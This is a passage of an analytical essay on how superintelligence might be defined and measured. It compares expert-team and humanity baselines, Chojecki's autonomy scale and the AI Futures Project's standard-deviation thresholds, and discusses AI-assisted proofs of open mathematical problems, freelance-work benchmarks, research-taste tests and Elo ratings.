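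Genewein and colleagues rejected one alternative, which they call "human obsolescence", as too demanding. An AI would meet this standard if it did virtually as well alone as with a large group of people helping, and the standard doesn't need a hypothetical organisation.

Making human experts obsolete is a higher bar than outperforming them, possibly a much higher one. Suppose that an AI scores 90 on some task, the experts with 2010 technology score 60, and the AI and the experts together score 95. The AI easily beats the experts, but they still improve its work, so they aren't obsolete. If people can keep using AI to extend their own abilities, they might keep contributing long after AI outperforms every organisation working without it.

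The paper's other objection is that the name could mislead, because even if people could add nothing to the AI's thinking, somebody would still have to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile. The paper keeps the definition based on an organisation of experts.

One clear advantage of the alternative is that researchers could test it. They could give a task to a model alone and to the same model working with people, much as METR did when it compared people using two different models. The main definition can't be tested this way because the experts it describes do not exist.

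### A scale with an expert team near the top

In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) tries to quantify the comparison with a team. The scale is modelled on the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by how much energy they could use. It runs from AAI-0, software that follows a fixed script, to AAI-4, full AGI, with superintelligence above it at AAI-5 (AAI stands for autonomous AI). Chojecki expects general AI to come from large numbers of cooperating agents, and so thinks researchers should learn from societies and organisations as well as individual minds.

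The scale has ten axes, including planning, memory, coordination and economic output. On each, an AI's raw result r becomes a score between 0 and 1:

(r − L)/(U − L)

L is the result of a strong existing system, such as a well-tuned single agent. U is a target, and Chojecki suggests using an expert team's result or the highest possible result on the test. If the single agent gets 40 on a planning test and the expert team gets 80, an AI that gets 70 scores 0.75.

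Results above U still score 1, so an AI that got 160 on an open-ended version of the planning test would score the same as one that got 80. The axis can show that an AI has matched the team, but not how far ahead it is. This is a serious limitation in a scale meant to extend to superintelligence.

The overall index is a weighted geometric mean, which penalises uneven ability. With equal weights, an AI that scored 1 on nine axes and 0.01 on the tenth would get 0.63, while an ordinary average would give it 0.90. This suits a measure of breadth, because an organisation with one very weak department may fail at the whole project.

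In Chojecki's framework, an AI moves from the lower levels to superintelligence by improving itself. The coefficient κ (kappa) measures how much an AI's capability grows for each unit of resources it chooses to use. A theorem shows that an AAI-3 agent that improves fast enough will eventually reach AAI-5. The theorem's usefulness depends on whether any real system can sustain that rate, which is an empirical question.

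The expert team in Chojecki's scale is easier to assemble than the organisation that Genewein and colleagues describe, because an evaluator could quickly hire and test five specialists. But an AI's score would depend on the team, because five specialists and 5,000 specialists would give different values of U.

### Can anyone apply the test?

METR's experience suggests that human measurements stop being available well before tasks reach ten years in length. METR (2026) noted in March that its earlier suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The new suite has much longer tasks, but most of the human times for those are estimates. Timing one person on a month-long task is expensive, and nobody will put 30,000 experts on a problem for a decade to produce a baseline.

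Even with unlimited money, no one could run the test as written, because today's experts know what their fields have discovered since 2010 and can't unlearn it. The nearest practical substitute would be to train an AI only on material from before 2010 and give it a problem that a whole field solved over the following decade. Keeping later knowledge out of the training data would be hard. The field would also be an imperfect stand-in for the organisation of experts, since its members used newer tools as they appeared and worked on many problems at once.

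Genewein and colleagues don't need anyone to run the contest, because they use it to illustrate a region on a continuous scale. The scale is a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the paper's authors:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment with a goal, V is how well the agent does in it, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, and simpler ones count for more. Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. This explains why the paper uses a rough threshold, which only requires a superintelligence to be far above a median human on the scale. A regulator deciding whether a particular system counts as superintelligent would need something more precise.

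Real organisations are also easier to beat than the well-coordinated one in the definition. If a company achieved half of what its staff could achieve with perfect coordination, an AI that did 50% better than the company would reach only three-quarters of that potential. An AI could therefore outcompete every existing company and research institute without being a superintelligence in this sense. Real organisations are the better comparison for someone worried about which organisations will hold power.

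The same threshold also varies in difficulty from field to field, as these rough judgements show:

| Field | What thousands of experts add to the best one | What 2010 technology rules out | Could an AI be ten times faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | Often little beyond a few good collaborators | Little | Yes |
| Software | A lot, because large programs divide into parts | AI coding tools | Yes, on many tasks |
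| Forecasting world events | A little, and the gain soon runs out | Little | Yes, but speed hardly matters |
| Drug development | Almost everything beyond the first idea | CRISPR and AI prediction of protein shapes | Not in trials that follow patients for years |

300,000 person-years may produce a revolution in one of these fields and very little in another, so person-years may not be a common unit of achievement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which every extra unit is the same amount of improvement, as every extra degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, nobody can show that beating the experts at mathematics is as large an achievement as beating them at drug development. The definition covers virtually all tasks, so an AI that outperformed the experts early in mathematics would not meet it until it also outperformed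 them in the fields where a large organisation is hardest to beat.

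## Has AI outdone humanity by solving famous open problems?

Nobody can run a contest between an AI and 30,000 experts, but famous unsolved problems are a rough substitute. If a whole profession has failed to answer a question, an AI that answers it has done something no person or organisation had managed. Between October and early December 2026, AI settled four such problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. But during the same period, the best public model did worse than a single professional on most of the freelance projects in one test.

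### What AI solved

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. According to the hypothesis, the inputs at which the Riemann zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some that mathematicians already understood. The positions of these inputs, called zeros, determine how regularly prime numbers occur. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for that number is off by at most 1.1 million.

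In August an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. According to Anthropic, it did show that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros are on the critical line, up from the 41.6% that human mathematicians had established.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting and steering the work towards a similar situation for the real problem. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, just under six weeks.

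*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge therefore released only the 17-million-line version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Experts had already vetted the library's formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, not an easier one that looked similar. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checking programs, written in different programming languages, found every step valid. On 25 November a group at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026),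 in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that both versions passed all his own checks.

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a limit on how fast any computer could solve certain logic puzzles. In one such puzzle, 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The best known methods were much faster, at roughly 1.31ⁿ steps, but their running time still squared whenever n doubled. The hypothesis was that every method's running time must grow this way in the worst case, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*.

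On 26 October OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), with a Lean proof, and Anthropic posted another refutation. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The algorithm's running time grows more slowly than is possible under the hypothesis, but Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that it is faster than brute force only on puzzles with more than 10^10000 variables. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so the algorithm has no practical use.

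In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed in 2009. It concerns how much of its input a computer has to read to answer a yes-or-no question. On some specially constructed inputs, a quantum computer can read exponentially less than an ordinary one. The proof means that this exponential advantage disappears on most random inputs. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the startup's research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson wrote that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have read and understood it.

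The invariant subspace problem, which had been open since at least the 1950s, concerns linear operators, rules that transform the points of a space while keeping straight lines straight. In a space with finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates, every such rule maps some smaller part of the space, such as a line through the origin, into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the same is true in Hilbert space, which can have infinitely many dimensions. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with a counterexample. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

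### Where a single professional still does better

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. Evaluators judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. At launch, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* put Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, and both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

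The professional's work was therefore still better on almost 59% of the projects. This baseline is much lower than the top-expert baseline, since each project's human result comes from a competent professional who needn't be the best in the field.

AI also does badly at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and the paper's estimate of 77% for a human. With only 92 pairs, the 95% margin of error on the model's score is about ten points, so it may have done little better than chance. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

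The AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis was an internal model, which might do better on these tests than public models do. But the internal and public models would have to differ enormously for that to explain how AI could prove what no mathematician had managed to prove since 1859 and still do worse than a freelancer.

### Humanity's record and humanity's capacity

Humanity's record on a task is the best result anyone has achieved so far. The humanity baseline is humanity's capacity, meaning the best it could do, but an open problem shows only its record.

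An AI can do something no human has done without exceeding what humanity could do. A pocket calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has ever multiplied, but people could have multiplied them if they had bothered. Solving an open problem is better evidence of outdoing humanity only to the extent that people seriously tried to solve it.

If 200 mathematicians had worked full time on the Riemann hypothesis in each of the 167 years since 1859, which is probably an overestimate, they would have put in 33,400 person-years. That is about a ninth of the 300,000 in the organised-group baseline of Genewein and colleagues.

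But if research output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, the 200 mathematicians, who had far more time, would have achieved about a third more than 30,000 experts could in ten years. A million capable mathematicians working for ten years would achieve about four times as much as the 200, so humanity could still be capable of much more than it has achieved. The example uses a million people, not eight billion, because most people couldn't contribute to number theory without years of training.

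The answer depends on how much time humanity gets. Alpöge's timeline covers about six weeks. In the same model, a million mathematicians would achieve only about a twentieth as much in six weeks as the 200 did in 167 years, so they would be very unlikely to find a proof. Alpöge and Claude therefore almost certainly passed the humanity baseline on this problem if humanity gets the same time as the AI, but nobody knows whether they did if humanity gets ten years.

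One person may have come close to a proof without AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, a year earlier than planned. Within about eight hours, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Mowshowitz writes that Masullo describes the draft as far from ready. If Masullo can repair it, a single human will have proved the hypothesis without AI, and Claude's proof will be weak evidence that AI has surpassed what humanity could do.

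Humanity's failure to solve the other problems probably understates its capacity by more. Many results in computer science assumed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true, and people who believe a hypothesis have little reason to spend years trying to refute it. Researchers posted simpler refutations within days, as Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Some of them may have used AI, and an argument is much easier to find when you know that one exists. Still, the simpler refutations suggest that the problem was hard partly because people were looking in the wrong direction. The invariant subspace counterexample fits into five pages, so people could have found it without a large organisation, although specialists had tried and failed for decades.

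The AI efforts also had more money than human researchers did. Genewein and colleagues list the Aaronson-Ambainis proof and the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis among tasks that AI can do today "only at steep financial and compute costs". Theoretical computer science has never had a budget that large for one question.

Companies also rarely announce the problems their AI fails to solve, so a list of successes could contain only the problems that happened to suit AI. Yudkowsky argues, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that this objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis because people had named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

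Forecasters also expected the problem to stay open for years. A week before the announcement, Metaculus users predicted a solution in about 2035. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, adds that Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. These predictions are a good reply to the charge of cherry-picking, but they concern how hard the problem was for AI, not how much humanity could have done.

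### How much of the work was human?

Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends heavily on earlier human mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that it uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years, Torres reports. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, had a similar first impression that the proof used the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of theory that connects number theory with other parts of mathematics. The argument also descends from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov developed for an easier version of the problem.

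Similarly, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI to prove that solutions of several fluid equations can break down in a finite time. Tao (2026) described the result as an extension of an approach that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed.

This inheritance doesn't make the comparison unfair, because any human proof would have used the same literature, just as James Maynard's work on prime numbers used earlier mathematicians' results. Any number theorist could read the papers Claude learned from, but none could master all of them, which gives Claude an advantage over individual experts and perhaps over teams of experts.

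Alpöge's contribution is harder to set aside, because he is part of the humanity that the AI is supposed to have beaten. According to Torres, Quanta contrasted his months of guiding Claude with OpenAI's October release of hundreds of results, most of them from a single prompt. In August, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. By November the mathematics had advanced, the model may have improved, and an expert was choosing the direction, so we can't tell which of these made the difference. Someone could find out by giving the same model everything published before October 2026 and letting it work without Alpöge.

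If Anthropic's model really found the algorithm with "no human input", the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is better evidence of what AI can do alone. But the human record it beat is less impressive, so the strongest evidence about AI working alone and the strongest evidence about AI beating a determined human effort come from different problems.

### Do checkable problems favour AI?

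All four solutions passed a computer check, which gives us more confidence in them. Computer checks also help an AI solve problems that it fails on most attempts, because it can try thousands of times and a checker can discard the failures with very little effort. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one success, which the checker will find.

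Now suppose an AI writes 256 research proposals, one of which is excellent, and no computer can tell which. A judge compares them in pairs, with the winner of each pair going on to the next round. The excellent proposal has to win eight rounds. If the judge picks the better proposal 60% of the time, like the best model in *TASTE*, the chance that it survives is 1.7%. With a judge who is right 77% of the time, it is 12%. Neither is good, but the human judge is seven times more likely to end up with the right proposal. (Real judges would do better than this when one proposal is obviously superior.)

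In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. The contrast between the Riemann hypothesis and *TASTE* fits their point well.

It fits the Remote Labor Index less well. Freelance work is usually open-ended and people have to judge the results, yet the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about thirteen months. If that continues, AI could match the professionals on most of these projects fairly soon. Perhaps AI can learn to judge the quality of finished work from enough examples, while judging which research will matter is harder because the answer may take years to appear.

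Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't generalise far beyond mathematics and coding, so that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky expects the methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. These views are compatible if wedding plans are hard to test, but they leave open how much valuable work is testable. Making AI better is partly testable, since researchers can measure whether a training script runs faster, but choosing which experiment to run looks more like a matter of taste.

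Some critics think that even in mathematics, the real goal is understanding rather than a checkable answer. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people must be able to share and understand a proof, and that it should give them insight. By this standard, AI had not proved the Riemann hypothesis as of November. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, was 265 pages long on 22 November and still depended on thirteen unproved statements.

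I would separate settling whether a statement is true from explaining why it is true. AI has clearly beaten humanity's record on the first task. The second is unfinished for the Riemann hypothesis, but De Toffoli and Duede's objection is much weaker for the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, because human experts already understand that proof.

### Why the milestones don't arrive in order

AI can pass the humanity baseline on some tasks before it passes the top expert on others. Suppose a new AI in the world of Ana, Ben and Chloe scores 98 on the proof and 60 on everything else. It beats the 95 that the three scored together on the proof, but Chloe alone writes a much better contract. The baselines are still nested, because on any one task, beating humanity as a whole also means beating the best individual.

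A single ordered list of milestones, such as Musk's, makes it easy to miss how uneven AI's abilities are. If each milestone requires AI to win at nearly every task, AI must reach them in order, because each milestone includes the earlier ones. But success at one task doesn't show that AI has reached the earlier milestones. Someone who learned that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis could easily assume that it had passed "expert level" long ago, but AI hasn't matched an ordinary professional on most of the Remote Labor Index.

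The milestones may also arrive closer together than the list suggests, because each one depends on the tasks AI does worst. If judging research is the last skill at which AI overtakes the top expert, AI may by then have been ahead of whole professions in mathematics and programming for years. The remaining gap to the humanity baseline would depend on how much a crowd improves on the best individual judge, which is often very little when nobody can check the answer. If the last tasks are huge projects such as developing drugs, the gap could be much larger.

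## How far above the best human must a superintelligence be?

Bostrom (2014) defines superintelligence as AI that "greatly exceeds" human performance, and other definitions use "far" or "substantially". None of them specifies how large the gap must be. Readers could disagree about whether an AI that made 5% fewer errors than the best radiologist "greatly exceeds" that radiologist's performance.

Measuring how far an AI is above the best human requires a unit, and test scores make a poor one. In the three-person world, an AI ten points better than Ana at the proof would have a perfect score, while one ten points better than Chloe at the contract would have 85. "Twice as good" makes sense for pages transcribed per day, but it is unclear what a diagnosis twice as good as the best doctor's would be.

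Another option is to use the gap between ordinary professionals and the best one in their field as the unit. Almost every field has such a gap, so the unit applies to tasks as different as algebra and negotiation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its definition of superintelligence on this gap in its *AI Futures Model* (2025).

### TED-AI and ASI

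The project's model has one milestone for AI that matches the best humans and another for AI that is well ahead of them. The first is Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Despite the word "dominating", the definition requires no margin over those experts.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses the term more strictly. His post *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* describes AIs that "strictly dominate" top human experts. He later explained that this means you would strictly prefer to hire the AI over any human expert in important fields such as mechanical engineering, leaving aside narrow experience specific to the job. An AI that only matched the best engineer would not qualify.

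The names of these thresholds are a poor guide to how high they are. The charts in the project's August 2026 forecasts, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), use "AGI" to mean TED-AI, and the Metaculus question on superintelligence sets its bar at nearly the same level.

The project's own bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is higher. In nearly every kind of cognitive work, an ASI must lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional.

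Raw scores give odd results under this rule. On the proof, the median score in the three-person world is 50 and the best is 90, so an ASI would need 90 + 2 × 40 = 170 out of 100. On the contract, the median is 64 and the best is 75, so it would need 97. The project avoids this by measuring the gaps by how rare each level of ability is.

### Turning rank into distance

The project explains its method in detail for a milestone called the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), which applies the same rule to one job. It compares the AI with the researchers at a company trying to build AGI on research taste, which means choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

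An AI that beats every researcher at the company is simply first in the ranking, whether it leads by a little or a lot. The method therefore imagines more researchers:

1. Suppose that the process that produced the company's researchers could go on producing them without limit, as if the company could recruit from parallel Earths.
2. Find the percentage of all these researchers that the AI outperforms.
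3. Use the normal curve to convert that percentage into SDs above the median. For example, 50% is 0 SDs, 84% is 1 and 99.9% is about 3.1.
4. Check whether the AI's lead over the best real researcher is at least twice that researcher's lead over the median.

If s is the number of SDs above the median, the threshold is:

s(SIAR) − s(best) = 2 × (s(best) − s(median))

The median researcher is at 0, so the AI has to be three times as far above the median as the best human is.

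Suppose the company has 1,000 researchers, and its best one outperforms 99.9% of the imagined ones. That researcher is 3.1 SDs above the median, so the threshold is 9.3 SDs. On a normal curve, about one person in 10^20 is that far above the median. Even if all of the roughly eight billion people alive trained as AI researchers, it would take more than ten billion Earths to expect one that good.

A small change in the starting figure changes the SD threshold only a little, but it greatly changes how rare such a person would be. The best of 1,000 random people is, on average, slightly higher, at 3.2 SDs. Starting from 3.2 raises the threshold to 9.6 SDs and makes the person more than twenty times rarer.

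The size of the group matters much more. This table applies the rule to groups of different sizes, treating the best of N people as one in N:

| People in the group | Best person, in SDs above the median | Threshold, in SDs | How rare such a person would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 1 in 670 billion |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 1 in 10^20 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 11.2 | 1 in 3 × 10^28 |
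| 8 billion | 6.3 | 19.0 | 1 in 10^80 |

Nearly half a million people alive today could pass the threshold for a group of ten if they had the training. When the group includes everyone alive, the threshold rises to about one person for every atom in the observable universe.

However rare that person is, the rule compares the AI with individuals, so it doesn't settle whether the AI would beat a group. Lifland now estimates that the experiments a top researcher chooses are worth about four times as much as a median researcher's. The project's model multiplies that value by a roughly constant factor for each extra SD, at least around the human range. If the factor held up to the threshold, an AI at that level would choose experiments worth 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much as a median researcher's.

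Whether 64 is enough to beat the company depends on λ, the exponent that governs how research output grows with the number of researchers. If λ is 0.5, a thousand median researchers together produce 32 times as much as one, which is less than the AI produces. If λ is 0.75, they produce 178 times as much, far more than the AI. In either case, eight billion people would produce far more than a single copy of the AI.

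### The remote-work tests

A ranking against imaginary people is hard to apply to a real system, so the project also describes what each AI could do. A TED-AI, if placed in the present day with the resources of a large tech company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. It only has to be able to do any 10% of them at once, using no more than half of the country's AI-relevant computing power.

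This allows for an AI that takes a lot of computing power to run. If an AI only just met the limit, and computing needs grew in proportion to the number of jobs, all of the country's AI computing power would be enough for only a fifth of the jobs, so people would still be doing most remote work when the AI passed.

The test may also be easier to meet than the definition behind it. Most people in remote-work jobs aren't top experts, and an AI could do their jobs fully without matching the best person in the field. The hardest jobs could all be in the 5% that the test leaves out. But automating a whole job means handling every part of it reliably, which is harder than matching an expert on a set of separate tasks.

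The ASI test uses the same 95% of jobs, the same resources and the same three months, but the AI has to do each job at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional.

The definition of the median professional therefore matters. In the AI Futures Project's test, it is the person who would be in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, an American university entrance exam, had trained professionally for the job. If the test counted only people who actually work in the profession, the bar would depend on how many of them there are and how good they are.

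Suppose that, among all SAT takers given the same training, the median theoretical physicist would be 2 SDs above average and the best one 5 SDs above. If the comparison group is actual physicists, the gap between the median and the best is 3 SDs, and an ASI has to reach 5 + (2 × 3) = 11 SDs. If the group is all SAT takers, the gap is 5 SDs and an ASI has to reach 5 + (2 × 5) = 15. Comparing only with actual members would therefore set a lower bar for a profession that accepts only brilliant people.

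The adjustment solves the problem of small professions only if the best human also comes from the standard group. If the best human were still the best of ten real specialists, the threshold could again be as low as 3.8 SDs. Judging by its explanation, the project intends to standardise the whole trained population, but the test itself redefines only the median professional.

The project warns that its model translates ability at AI research into general ability only very roughly. The model mainly tracks how well AI can speed up AI research, so its TED-AI and ASI milestones are less well supported than its SIAR milestone.

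### How well does the rule hold up?

Abilities may not follow a normal curve. *Extremes, Outliers, and GOATs*, by the computer scientist Allen Downey, describes a ladder of chess players in which each beats the one below 90% of the time. If skill followed a normal curve, a ladder starting with a complete beginner would reach an average player after two steps and one of the best after four. Chess skill is closer to a log-normal distribution, so the ladder has at least two more steps.

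This doesn't affect the conversion itself, which uses only rank, because stretching the scale of chess skill would leave every player in the same order. But it changes how much ability 9.3 SDs represent. In the transcription example, the average person copies 40 pages a day and the SD is 8, so the best of 1,000 people copies about 65 pages and a superintelligent transcriber about 114, less than twice as many. If each SD instead multiplies ability, as in the project's model of research taste, the AI at the threshold is 16 times as good as the best human.

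A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected to working out SDs backwards from people's ranks in this way, arguing that an SD should be a fixed amount of something. In the reader's example, an SD is always one metre per second of running speed, so the average runner does 5 metres per second and someone 10 SDs above average does 15. On that scale, the best of eight billion people would run at about 11 metres per second, and the ASI rule would require 24, an ordinary speed for a car. The objection is right for running, but research taste has no comparable unit, so rank may be the best available measure of it.

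A more serious problem is that nobody has observed the far end of the curve. The best person alive would be about 6.3 SDs above the median, so the last third of the range up to 9.3 lies beyond anyone who could be tested. Jeanne Calment's lifespan suggests that fitted curves can fail even at the edge of the observed range. A survey with only twelve responses found that research taste rises about as fast per SD near the top of the human range as it does lower down, but the survey didn't cover levels above that range.

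There may also be a limit to what a human brain can do. No one on any number of parallel Earths could multiply as fast as a pocket calculator, so a calculator and a supercomputer both outperform 100% of the imagined people, which puts both infinitely far above the median. On any task with such a limit, the method can't distinguish an AI slightly above the limit from one that is vastly better.

The factor of two is also a choice. This table keeps the company of 1,000 researchers and Lifland's estimate of research taste, and changes only the factor:

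| AI's lead over the best human, as a multiple of the best human's lead over the median | Threshold, in SDs | How rare such a person would be | Research taste compared with the median researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 1 in 3 billion | 16 times |
| 2 | 9.3 | 1 in 10^20 | 64 times |
| 3 | 12.4 | 1 in 5 × 10^34 | 256 times |

Two or three people alive might qualify at a factor of one if everyone had the training. At a factor of two, almost certainly nobody would, which is a sensible result for a definition of "superintelligence". But a factor of 1.5 would also rule everyone out, since only about one person in 200 trillion would qualify, so the method gives no reason to choose two in particular.

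Small changes in the estimates also move the threshold, even when the definition stays the same. Before August, Lifland put the top researcher's taste at 3.7 times the median, which made the threshold about 51 times the median. Raising the estimate to 4 moved the threshold to 64, and Halstead's estimate of 4.35 moves it to 82.

An earlier version, in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), was ambiguous about what "twice" meant. It described the gap as two times greater "in log space", and also as "2 doublings more", than the gap between the top and median researchers. If the best researcher is ten times as good as the median, the SIAR is 100 times as good as the best researcher under the first wording and 40 times as good under the second. The two wordings agree only if the best researcher is four times as good as the median, which is Lifland's current estimate.

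### Margins in statistics, speed and money

Chojecki's scale, which compares AI with teams of experts, uses a statistical margin for superintelligence. For each family of tasks, it divides the AI's average lead over the experts by the standard error, which measures how much the lead could vary by chance. The result must be at least 2 (Chojecki's suggested value) in every family. The formal condition also lists a weaker requirement, at least 95% of the families, which Chojecki keeps only as a reminder.

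This margin measures how certain the lead is, but it is a poor measure of its size. Suppose an AI averages 0.81 on a family of tasks and the experts average 0.80, and the difference between them varies from task to task with an SD of 0.1. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 0.02 and the margin is 0.5, so the AI fails. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 0.005 and the margin is 2, so it passes with the same lead. An AI with a lead five times as large would fail if there were only nine tasks. A statistical margin guards well against luck, but it doesn't show that the AI "greatly" exceeds the experts.

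Chojecki also lets an evaluator replace the experts with the best automated systems. The AI then has to outperform those systems, and the bar may no longer depend on human performance.

Speed and number of copies are easier to measure than standard deviations. Kokotajlo and Lifland also required a SIAR to finish tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best researcher, while running 30 times as many copies as the company had human researchers, on 5% of the company's computing budget. At a company with 1,000 researchers, 30,000 copies would do the work of 900,000 copies of its best researcher, before any losses from working in parallel. This margin is so large that the milestone partly compares the AI with a group rather than an individual.

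The December version dropped those requirements. Its SIAR must show the required level of research taste using 1% of the company's computing power, and be able to automate all the company's coding using 5%. This version kept the name and the factor of two, but greatly lowered the requirement for quantity. By contrast, Genewein and colleagues require speed but no margin in quality.

Whether an AI meets a cost limit depends partly on the price of computing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. At that rate, an AI that was 100 times too expensive would meet the limit in a little over three years without getting any better at the task. A cost limit therefore makes sense for asking when AI will replace people in the economy, but it is an odd test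 of intelligence.

Greenblatt suggests measuring how much AI speeds up the people who build it. A fivefold speedup means the AI is as useful to a company as having its employees work five times faster, when the company spends as much on running the AI as on salaries. Research as a whole would speed up by less, because experiments still take time and computing power. In the April 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that progress in AI software would be 25 times faster with an AI that matches the best researcher, 250 times faster with a SIAR and 2,000 times faster with an ASI.

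A company could observe an acceleration, but not a researcher at 9.3 SDs, though even today's acceleration is difficult to measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead collected estimates for coding alone that run from 1.04 times, the bottom of a METR study's range, to 4 times, the average in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's employees. METR thinks its figure is too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part, and Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much it helps them. Kokotajlo's own estimate is 2 times.

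## Can chess-style Elo ratings measure the margin outside games?

While standard deviations describe how rare an AI's ability would be among people, Elo ratings describe how often one player beats another, which is easier to observe. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, designed the system for chess, and many other games and sports now use versions of it. Players gain points when they do better than their ratings predict and lose points when they do worse.

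If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, that player's expected score (counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½) is:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 76%.

| Rating lead | Expected score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 1,000 to 1 |

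Every 400 points of Elo lead multiplies the odds by ten. Conversely, a player who scores a share s of the game points has an Elo lead of 400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s)).

The Elo system assumes that odds multiply along a chain. If Ana scores 10 to 1 against Ben, and Ben scores 10 to 1 against Chloe, then Ana should score 100 to 1 against Chloe, even if the two have never played. This assumption makes it possible to state a margin too large to observe directly, but it is also the one most likely to fail.

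### How far ahead are chess engines?

According to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Magnus Carlsen still has the highest human rating in December 2026, at 2804, but Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are 12 points behind. A 12-point lead gives an expected score of 51.7%, so the three are nearly tied as the best-human baseline in chess.

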